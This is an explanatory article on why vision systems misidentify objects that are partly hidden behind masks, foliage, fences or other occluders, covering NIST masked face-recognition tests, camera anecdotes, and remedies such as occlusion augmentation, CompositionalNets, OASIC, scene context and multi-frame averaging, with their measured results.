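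Most car radars use radio waves with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, which pass through fog and partly through thin foliage. Radar also measures the speed of whatever reflects the waves. It may therefore detect a person walking behind a hedge when a camera can't. But it gives a much coarser picture than a camera, so it may not be able to distinguish a person from a deer.

How much of a radar signal passes through metal mesh depends on the size of the holes. A metal window screen, with holes of 1 or 2 millimetres, reflects most of the signal, while a chain-link fence, with holes several centimetres wide, lets most of it through. These strengths and limits follow from how the sensors work, but they don't show how often a system that combines cameras, lidar and radar misidentifies things behind a fence.

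### Faces behind masks

The figures for face recognition are much more precise, because millions of people wore similar masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They used operational photographs from immigration applications and border crossings, but added the masks digitally.

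Each algorithm gave a pair of photographs a similarity score and accepted them as showing the same person if the score passed a threshold. Ngan and colleagues set the threshold so that an algorithm would accept no more than 1 in 100,000 impostors, then measured how often it rejected the right person.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020) repeated the test with 65 newer algorithms. The next table gives the share of genuine matches that the algorithms rejected, and how many times more often the median algorithm rejected them when the traveller wore a mask.

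| | Algorithms from before mid-March 2020 | Algorithms from later in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithms, no mask | about 0.3% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Best algorithms, with mask | about 5% | 2.4% to 5% |
| Some others that do well without masks | 20% to 50% | up to 10% to 40% |
| Median increase, mask below the nose | 10 times | 6 times |
| Median increase, typical mask | 25 times | 20 times |
| Median increase, mask near the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

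When an automatic gate's false rejection rate rises from 0.3% to 5%, the gate rejects 50 of every 1,000 genuine travellers instead of 3, so nearly 17 times as many need manual checks. The algorithm still retains about 95% of its accuracy, which is impressive when the largest mask covers about 70% of the face.

During 2020, the median rate of wrongful rejection with masks fell by about a quarter, while some developers cut theirs by as much as a factor of ten. Ngan and colleagues did not know which algorithms had been designed for masks, but they took the large reductions as evidence that some developers had adapted. By then, the best results with masks were about as good as the best results without them had been in mid-2017.

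Developers can probably adapt recognition systems to masks more easily than to foliage, because a mask always covers the same part of the face and leaves the eyes in view, while a branch can cover any part of an animal in any pattern. The gains with masks are therefore weak evidence that developers could make similar gains with foliage.

Error rates varied with the mask's colour as well as its coverage. Many algorithms made more errors with black and red masks than with white and light-blue ones, and NIST couldn't identify why. Masks of the same shape hide the same amount of the face whatever their colour, so this is further evidence that hidden pixels don't account for all the errors.

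The digital masks had uniform colours and fitted each face. The tests left out two possible effects of real masks. A dark mask could change the camera's exposure, and patterned cloth could make the face harder to locate. The people in the photographs were cooperating and mostly looking at the camera. The algorithms date from 2020 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

### Home cameras and marines

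Press reports of errors by home cameras are anecdotal, and most of the errors have more likely explanations than occlusion. *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes cameras that send their owners written descriptions of what they record. One camera misidentified the red glow of a car's brake lights as a fire at a neighbour's house, and a reflection in the window as a tornado. Another owner's camera misidentified a raccoon as a bear.

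Only one case in the report involves something like an occluder. A camera in Florida described someone jumping from a roof, when its owner had only stood up quickly on her screened porch. She suggested that the screen might have distorted the view, which is plausible, but nobody recorded the same movement without the screen. Companies that sell the cameras say the descriptions are usually accurate or improving, but the report gives no error rates.

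A better-known story is about US marines who hid from a detector. Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the US defence research agency, told it to Paul Scharre, who included it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* and PC Gamer's *Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot* retell it from the book. The account is therefore second-hand, and neither article cites a test report.

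According to Root, marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two hid under a cardboard box, one held a stripped fir tree in front of him, and two somersaulted for 300 metres.

The somersaulting marines weren't hidden behind anything, although the story is often used to show that simple cover defeats AI. The system had learned to detect people who were walking, and Scharre attributes the failure to distributional shift, meaning that the inputs were unlike the training data. A walking fir tree and a moving box are unfamiliar as well as covered, so the story doesn't show whether cover or unfamiliarity caused the system to miss them. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the system would have detected a marine walking normally that day. Scharre told Task & Purpose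 that the test was not a guide to what AI could do in 2023.

### What happens after an error

Many systems give each answer a confidence score and act only on answers that score high enough. This protects against occlusion errors only if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. The toy classifier with 49 cells shows why they may not. If "bird" and "fence" are the only labels, a softmax gives the uncovered bird a score of 77%. When grey covers half of the bird, the classifier correctly answers "bird" with 65% confidence. When a fence covers the same cells, it wrongly answers "fence", also with 65% confidence. Confidence falls by the same amount in both cases, so no threshold could reject the wrong answer and keep the right one.

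In the NIST tests, similarity scores tended to fall when only the traveller wore a mask. The algorithms rejected more genuine travellers, which is inconvenient but fairly safe, and most also accepted slightly fewer impostors. When both photographs showed masks, scores tended to rise, and most algorithms accepted impostors 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would become between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The masks may make images of different people more similar. Two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, accepted impostors at a roughly constant rate.

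A system can also discard a correct detection because its score is low. Duclos and colleagues found that their system discarded some trunks in one of the forest photographs because the species was uncertain. The system used a single score for whether a tree was there and what species it was. A harvesting machine needs to avoid trunks of any species, so the researchers suggest a separate score for detection.

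How a system should handle a doubtful answer depends on how much time it has. At a border gate, a rejected traveller can try again, though Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may also fail if the algorithm consistently has trouble with masks. Staff often make the final decision after a rejection, but the NIST tests did not measure how accurate those decisions are.

A driverless car has to act within seconds. Slowing down gives it time to see more of a partly hidden object, but the flooded-lane recall shows that slowing isn't always enough. The recall over utility poles shows that a low score doesn't always lead to caution. A low score was one of the conditions under which a car might not avoid a pole, although the score apparently measured how much damage the object could do rather than how certain the software was.

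Home camera owners can watch the video after an alert and decide how to respond. One woman who received a fire warning watched the video and saw brake lights. This check works only when the system sends an alert. If a detector misses a person behind a branch, the owner has no reason to watch the video.

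## What reduces these errors?

Users can't correct errors that the system never reports, such as a person missed behind a branch, so preventing them requires changes to the model, its training or the camera. Researchers have reported large gains from several such changes, but some of these gains shrank or disappeared when others tested the same methods on different objects.

### Training with covered images

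Augmentation needs no new photographs. Cutout pastes a grey square over each training image at a random position and leaves the label unchanged. A network that recognises birds mainly by their heads will make errors whenever the square covers the head, so training pushes it to use wings and feet as well.

CutMix and Mixup also change the label. CutMix covers part of one photograph with a rectangular piece of another and divides the label between their classes by area. If a piece of a car photograph covers 30% of a bird photograph, the label becomes 70% "bird" and 30% "car". Mixup blends two whole photographs and divides the label in the same proportions.

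These labels can misrepresent what is visible. The bird's share of the label drops to 70% whether the piece of the car photograph covers only sky or hides the bird completely. TransMix, a later version of CutMix, sets the shares by a transformer's attention instead of by area. *MixPro* (2023) introduced a further variant and found that it made a small DeiT more accurate than TransMix or standard training did, no matter how much of the image was covered by black patches.

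Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) report Cutout's best result here in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained VGG-16 on clear views of vehicles cropped from COCO photographs, then tested it on vehicles behind real occluders. They also tried CutPaste, their own stronger augmentation, which covers the training images with white, noisy or textured boxes and with objects cut from other photographs.

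| Training of VGG-16 | Nothing hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% |
| With Cutout | 99.3% | 90.9% | 87.5% | 75.3% |
| With CutPaste | 99.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% |

Only 73 test images fall in the most heavily covered group, so Cutout's 12-point gain there amounts to about nine images. The gain of nearly 9 points in the 40–60% group is harder to attribute to chance because that group has 306 images.

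Kassaw and colleagues found almost no benefit from Mixup or CutMix on their larger benchmark of real occlusion. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when more than half of the object was hidden.

| Network | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| DeiT | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Swin | +0.3 | −1.3 |

On the 552 images that people labelled, Mixup raised Swin's accuracy at this level by 2.8 points, but most of that gain disappears on the full test set.

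Kassaw and colleagues don't explain these small effects, but their experiment suggests some reasons. They added the augmentations while fine-tuning networks already trained on ImageNet. Developers of modern networks commonly use Mixup and CutMix in pretraining, so DeiT and Swin may have had little left to gain. The augmentations also produce blended images and rectangular patches, whereas the real occluders were often other animals. CutMix did raise ResNeXt-50's accuracy from 51.0% to 54.5% when the occluders were objects pasted from other photographs, which resemble CutMix's training images more closely.

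A fourth method, Deep Feature Augmentation, measures how an occluder changes a network's internal features and applies those changes to the features of unoccluded images during training. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that its results may have been mixed because they used different occluders in training and testing, whereas its developers had used the same artificial ones for both. Under the heaviest real occlusion, ResNeXt-50 scored 47.9% with the method and 49.6% without it.

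Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in missing patches of images before it learns any labels. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) found that this training made both a small vision transformer and ResNet-50 significantly more robust to masked patches on 100 ImageNet classes. Augmentations that remove patches also helped. But the test images had randomly masked patches too, so the result doesn't show whether the networks would be better at recognising objects behind leaves or wire.

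Photographs of objects behind real occluders may be more useful than pasted shapes. King, Leeds and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, trained the detector YOLOv3 to recognise ten grocery items and tested it on photographs with heavy occlusion. Its average recall, the share of items it found and named correctly, depended strongly on the training images:

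| Training images | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Each item alone | 51.1% |
| Partly covered items | 70.3% |
| Both | 79.2% |

The photographs of covered items all came from one home, so some of the improvement may come from learning what its cupboards and refrigerator look like. The test sets also appear to have differed in size, judging by the percentages for individual items, so the three averages are only roughly comparable.

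### Changing the network

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer et al., 2021) suggested that vision transformers could be a solution. It tested networks on images with some patches blacked out, either at random, in the most prominent parts of the image, or in the least prominent parts. The DeiT family of transformers was more robust than ResNet-50, a strong CNN used for comparison.

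This test favours transformers because the black squares coincide with the patches a transformer divides the image into. Each patch is either clean or completely black, so the transformer never has to separate an occluder from an object within a patch. The black squares can also cause errors in an ordinary ResNet-50, which Jain and colleagues found had classified such an image as "crossword puzzle".

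Kassaw and colleagues later confirmed that the best transformers are more accurate than CNNs under real occlusion, but they are also more accurate on clear images. Across the 14 combinations of network and training in the full results, accuracy on clear images and accuracy under the heaviest real occlusion have a correlation of 0.99. Each additional point of accuracy on clear images is associated with about 1.2 additional points under the heaviest occlusion. The correlation is still 0.99 when CompositionalNet, the weakest model, is excluded.

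The practical advice is therefore to choose the network that is most accurate on clear images of the objects in question. Kassaw and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold generally. In one exception, van Woerden and colleagues trained a new final layer for a CLIP-type model, which made it more accurate on clear images of vehicles but less accurate when artificial snow covered 30% of the image. So the rule seems safer for choosing among complete networks than for judging a change to one.

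Recurrent connections have improved accuracy in small networks, but adding layers has often worked about as well.

### Deciding which regions belong to the object

ResNet's scoring formula counts every cell of the feature map towards the label, even one that shows only a branch. CompositionalNets can instead assign a cell to an occluder. They keep the feature layers of an ordinary CNN and replace its final classification stage.

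To build this stage, Kortylewski and colleagues sort the CNN's features from all the training images into clusters. Many clusters correspond to recognisable parts, such as the top of a bicycle wheel. For each class, the model learns which clusters are likely to appear in each cell from each of four typical viewpoints. A car seen from the side, for instance, should have wheels near the bottom. The model also learns five general descriptions of occluders from photographs that contain none of the target objects. These descriptions don't specify positions, since an occluder can appear anywhere.

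For a new image, the model compares each cell with the part of the object it expects there and with the best-fitting description of an occluder. It then keeps the better fit:

score for a class = sum over all cells of the larger of (fit to the expected part, fit to an occluder)

The model calculates this score for every viewpoint and uses the highest. Suppose a cell over a branch fits "car" at 0.1, "bus" at 0.4 and "occluder" at 0.6. Without the occluder option, this cell would put "bus" ahead by 0.3. With it, each class gets the higher of its own score and the occluder's, so both get 0.6 and the cell doesn't affect the choice between them. But if the branch happened to fit "bus" at 0.7, the cell would still wrongly put "bus" ahead, by 0.1.

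CompositionalNets greatly improved accuracy on vehicles. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper with the same main title, added versions built on stronger CNNs. The next table gives accuracy on real COCO photographs in which 60% to 80% of the vehicle was hidden.

| Network | Trained on clear images | Trained with CutPaste |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 63.0% | 80.8% |
| CompositionalNet built on VGG-16 | 86.3% | 90.4% |
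| ResNeXt | 73.9% | 89.0% |
| CompositionalNet built on ResNeXt | 91.8% | 91.8% |

The method is most useful when the training images contain no occluders. With CutPaste, ResNeXt comes within 2.8 points of its compositional version, a difference of about two of the 73 images. An ordinary network with suitable training therefore achieves most of the gain on these vehicles.

The gains were smaller with a wider range of objects. On 100 ImageNet classes with pasted occluders, the best CompositionalNet averaged 49.7% accuracy over four levels of occlusion, compared with 46.5% for ResNeXt trained with Cutout. But the CompositionalNet was 2.9 percentage points less accurate when nothing was hidden.

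In Kassaw and colleagues' benchmark, CompositionalNet came last at every level of real occlusion. It retained 48% of its accuracy when more than half of the object was hidden, while VGG-16 retained 57%. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that their benchmark is much more complex than the vehicle tests, with more varied scenes and classes, and that methods designed for occlusion may assume few classes and familiar occluders.

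The objects may be another reason. Vehicles are rigid, so a few viewpoints can describe where their parts should be. Many of the benchmark's classes are animals, whose parts move as they turn, sit or stretch. Kortylewski and colleagues acknowledge that their method could model animals better.

A version that also models the surroundings had an average recall of only 8.9% on the groceries after training on clear images, compared with 51.1% for YOLOv3. King and colleagues attribute this to the crowded scenes, since the original tests mostly showed single vehicles with something in front of them. The method failed in two outside tests on different kinds of objects, so the vehicle results are a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere.

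### Greying out the occluder

OASIC, from Gijzen and colleagues, separates the occluder from the object before classification. It has four steps:

1. Find what doesn't belong. The researchers store features from one clear photograph of each of 196 types of car. A program called AnomalyDINO compares a new image with these features and gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1, which is higher if that part of the image looks unfamiliar.
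2. Grey it out. The system chooses a threshold for the image and paints every pixel above it mid-grey.
3. Estimate the severity. This is the average of the values over all pixels, before the system applies the threshold.
4. Choose a classifier. The researchers train several copies of the same network, each with random grey masks up to a different maximum share of the image (0%, 10%, 20% and so on). The system uses the copy whose maximum is closest to the estimated severity. An estimate of 0.62 would select the copy trained with masks of up to 60%.

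The threshold comes from Otsu's method, a standard technique that tries every possible value and picks the one that maximises:

share of pixels below × share of pixels above × (difference between the two groups' averages)²

This quantity is large when the threshold splits the pixels into two sizeable groups with very different values. But the method always produces two groups, so it may grey out part of a car that has nothing in front of it.

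Ordinary networks can react badly to blank patches, so each copy is trained with grey masks. This prepares it for both the missing parts and the grey that replaces the occluder.

Averaged over all levels of cover, OASIC's accuracy was 18.5 points higher than that of a classifier trained on cars behind vegetation. This comparison is more informative than the 23.7-point gain over a classifier trained on unobstructed cars, because the vegetation classifier was also trained on covered cars. Gijzen and colleagues also tested masking without choosing a classifier, and choosing a classifier without masking. The full system did better than either, which suggests that both parts help.

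The weakest step is finding the occluder when it hides most of the image. Gijzen and colleagues measured how well the pixel values separated occluders from everything else. Their score is the chance that a random pixel on an occluder gets a higher value than a random pixel elsewhere, so guessing would score 50%.

| Occluder | 20% of the image covered | 80% of the image covered |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 95.6% | 66.8% |
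| Smoke | 94.5% | 75.9% |
| Rubble | 94.4% | 58.4% |

When 80% of a car is covered, OASIC can barely distinguish the rubble from the visible parts of the car, so it may grey out some of those parts too. It still outperformed the other methods at high levels of cover.

OASIC also requires more preparation than an ordinary classifier, including clear reference photographs and a separate network trained for each level of cover. All these results come from its developers, who pasted real textures onto photographs of a single kind of object. A photograph of a car behind a real hedge would also have shadows and leaves in the background, which could make the hedge harder to isolate.

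### Using the scene

When an occluder hides most of an object, the object's surroundings can help a system identify it. A partly covered can in a kitchen cupboard is more likely to contain soup than soymilk if the household keeps its soymilk in the refrigerator.

King and colleagues turned this idea into two methods. One takes the scores from an ordinary detector and multiplies each by the label's share of the objects in that type of scene:

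new score = detector's score for the label × share of objects in this scene that have the label

Suppose the detector gives a partly hidden can a score of 0.6 for "soymilk" and 0.4 for "tomato soup". In the grocery photographs, tomato soup makes up 12.3% of the objects on the counter and soymilk 3.8%. Multiplying each score by the item's share gives 0.049 for tomato soup and 0.023 for soymilk, so the answer changes to tomato soup. A stricter calculation would also divide by each label's overall frequency, because the detector's scores already reflect how common each item was in its training images.

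The other method is to train a separate detector for each type of scene. A small network first classifies the image as showing a cupboard, a counter or a refrigerator, and the system then uses the matching detector.

| Test | YOLOv3 | Adjusted scores | Separate detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries, trained on clear images | 51.1% | 57.4% | not possible |
| Groceries, trained on covered images | 70.3% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
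| Groceries, trained on both | 79.2% | 81.1% | not tested |
| Litter outdoors | 29.7% | 28.6% | 37.9% |

The figures are average recall. Separate detectors weren't possible with the clear images because those photographs showed each item by itself, not in a kitchen scene.

Separate detectors gave the larger gains, but context may not be the only reason. Several items never appeared in certain places, so the detector for a cupboard had fewer labels to confuse. King and colleagues also trained several networks instead of one, which gives the system more capacity.

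Adjusting the scores reduced accuracy slightly on the litter photographs, where the scene gives little information about the object. Plastic bags, for example, made up 25% of the objects on pavement, 32% of those in vegetation and 30% of those on sand. Multiplying the scores by such similar shares favours common labels in every scene and does little to distinguish one scene from another. Recall for cups fell from 25% to zero.

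Context can also make an error certain. Soymilk never appeared in the cupboard in the grocery dataset, so its share there is zero, and a can of soymilk placed there will get a new score of zero even if the detector was 99% confident. This risk is greatest for systems meant to notice unusual things, such as an animal outside its normal habitat. Both methods also tended to confuse items that belong in the same scene.

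The grocery results also come from a single home, and the same scenes can appear in both training and test images. The results don't show whether a system would work in a kitchen that wasn't in its training images.

### Aligning and averaging video frames

The methods above are designed to make better use of one image. The frames of a video can together show more of the object than any single frame does. Pflugfelder and colleagues combine the frames into one clearer image and give it to an ordinary classifier.

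Suppose a person walks behind a bush and moves 6 pixels to the right between frames. Shifting the second frame 6 pixels to the left, the third 12 pixels, and so on keeps the person in the same place while the leaves appear to move. The average of the shifted frames then shows the person fairly sharply and the leaves blurred.

The person's speed isn't known in advance, so the system searches for the shift that gives the average image the highest contrast, measured by the variance of the pixel values (the average squared difference from their mean). A wrong shift blends light and dark parts of the person into grey, so the variance is lower than when the shift is right and those parts line up.

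The still background also produces a sharp image when the shift is zero, so the search has to exclude shifts near zero. Bright and dark areas elsewhere in the picture can dominate the variance. Pflugfelder and colleagues therefore measure contrast only in a small window, which the program places where consecutive frames differ most.

The method was tested on 300 artificial videos in which a cartoon ape moved behind grey triangles. At about 90% cover, CLIP identified the ape in 70.0% of the averaged images, compared with 2.0% of single frames. Below 90% cover, it identified the ape in every averaged image.

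Averaging the frames works because different frames expose different parts of the ape. If each frame showed a random tenth of it, 26 frames would show more than 90% at least once. In the videos with the heaviest cover, which had about 26 frames on average, 84% of the ape became visible at some point. The figure is lower, probably because the gaps didn't fall at random on the moving ape. Even the parts that became visible appear faintly in the average, since each is hidden in most frames.

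The increase from 2.0% to 70.0% came from an easy test. Every video showed the same flat drawing moving in a straight line at constant speed. Because "ape" was always the correct answer, the test didn't measure how often CLIP would answer "ape" for an averaged image of something else. The triangles were all one shade, whereas real leaves vary in brightness and would leave more noise in the average. The classifier was CLIP's ViT-B/32 from 2021, and a newer one might do better on both single frames and averages.

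Pflugfelder and colleagues also filmed three sequences of people walking behind foliage. The method produced a recognisable figure in all three, though the researchers had to place the window by hand when the camera was turning. They report a CLIP test for one sequence, filmed in a park, in which the correct label ranked first only after averaging. The method assumes sideways movement at a constant distance, which suits someone walking past the camera. It can't align images of a person who approaches the camera, and swinging arms and legs will blur because they don't move with the rest of the body.

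The method failed to find the best shift for a car behind a garden fence, which was 29 pixels per frame, because other shifts gave higher contrast. If the shift between frames matches the distance between slats, each slat lines up with the next one, and the average shows a sharp, high-contrast fence without revealing the car. A regular fence or mesh may therefore be harder for this method than irregular foliage, even if it covers less of the object.

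### Camera arrays and drones

A fixed camera gets no new views of an object that stands still behind leaves, but several cameras or one moving camera can provide them. A computer aligns the images for objects at a particular distance and combines them, so objects at that distance appear sharp while leaves closer to the cameras blur. Engineers call this a synthetic aperture because many small lenses act like one very wide lens.

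If viewpoints are too close together, the same leaf may block the view from each of them. If a leaf is 10 metres from the camera and a person stands 2 metres behind it, moving the camera 10 centimetres sideways shifts the covered area on the person by 2 centimetres (10 × 2 ÷ 10). A leaf 5 centimetres wide covers 6 centimetres of the person (5 × 12 ÷ 10), so the camera would have to move 30 centimetres to see everything behind it. Several layers of leaves require many more viewpoints.

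Pflugfelder and colleagues describe one foliage experiment with 88 cameras, and other systems that use a drone or a computer-controlled track. Some drones carry thermal cameras, which can help find people or animals warmer than their surroundings. They report that their video method produces images similar in quality to those from an earlier camera array, and also works above 75% cover, where the earlier method fails.

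The video method needs one ordinary camera and a moving object, so a fixed camera could combine views of someone walking past. Synthetic apertures generally need a still scene and accurately measured camera positions, which are hard to obtain in foliage. A drone could use this method to search a forest for someone lying on the ground.

### Comparing the remedies

The gains reported for these methods can't be ranked by size because the studies measured them differently. OASIC's 23.7-point gain is an average over many levels of occlusion, the grocery study measured a detector's recall, and the video method's 68-point gain comes from one drawing at one level of occlusion.

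| Remedy | Occlusion it suits | Data needed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout, CutMix or Mixup | Solid occluders like those in training | No new photographs | Mixed: Cutout helped VGG-16 on vehicles, but Mixup and CutMix did little in a larger test |
| Training on real covered objects | The types in the training photographs | Labelled photographs from similar places | Limited: ten items in one home |
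| A more accurate general network | Most types, though fine patterns remain difficult | A large training set, or a network already trained on one | Fairly strong: 14 models tested on thousands of real images |
| CompositionalNets | Solid occluders over rigid objects | Clear photographs of each class | Weak beyond vehicles: poor results in two outside tests |
| OASIC | Textured occluders that leave enough of the object to separate | Clear reference photographs and several trained copies | Limited: pasted occluders over cars |
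| Scene context | Any type, if objects stay in their usual places | Photographs labelled by scene | Limited: two small datasets, with one loss |
| Aligned video frames | Irregular fragmented occlusion, such as foliage | Video of an object in steady sideways motion | Limited: one drawing and a few real sequences |
| Camera arrays and drones | Fragmented occlusion over still objects | Many images from known positions | Reconstructions through foliage, but little evidence here on naming objects |

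When the system has only a single photograph to work from, choosing a more accurate network is the best-supported way to reduce these errors, and it requires no information about the occluder. Training on photographs of covered objects is a sensible addition if they resemble those the system will process in use. A wildlife camera that always points through the same bushes could supply such photographs, although someone would still have to label the animals.

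More views help more than further training when an occluder hides the feature that distinguishes two objects. If a branch covers the throat patch that separates two species of sparrow, further training cannot recover the patch from that image. A second frame might show it once the bird moves its head.
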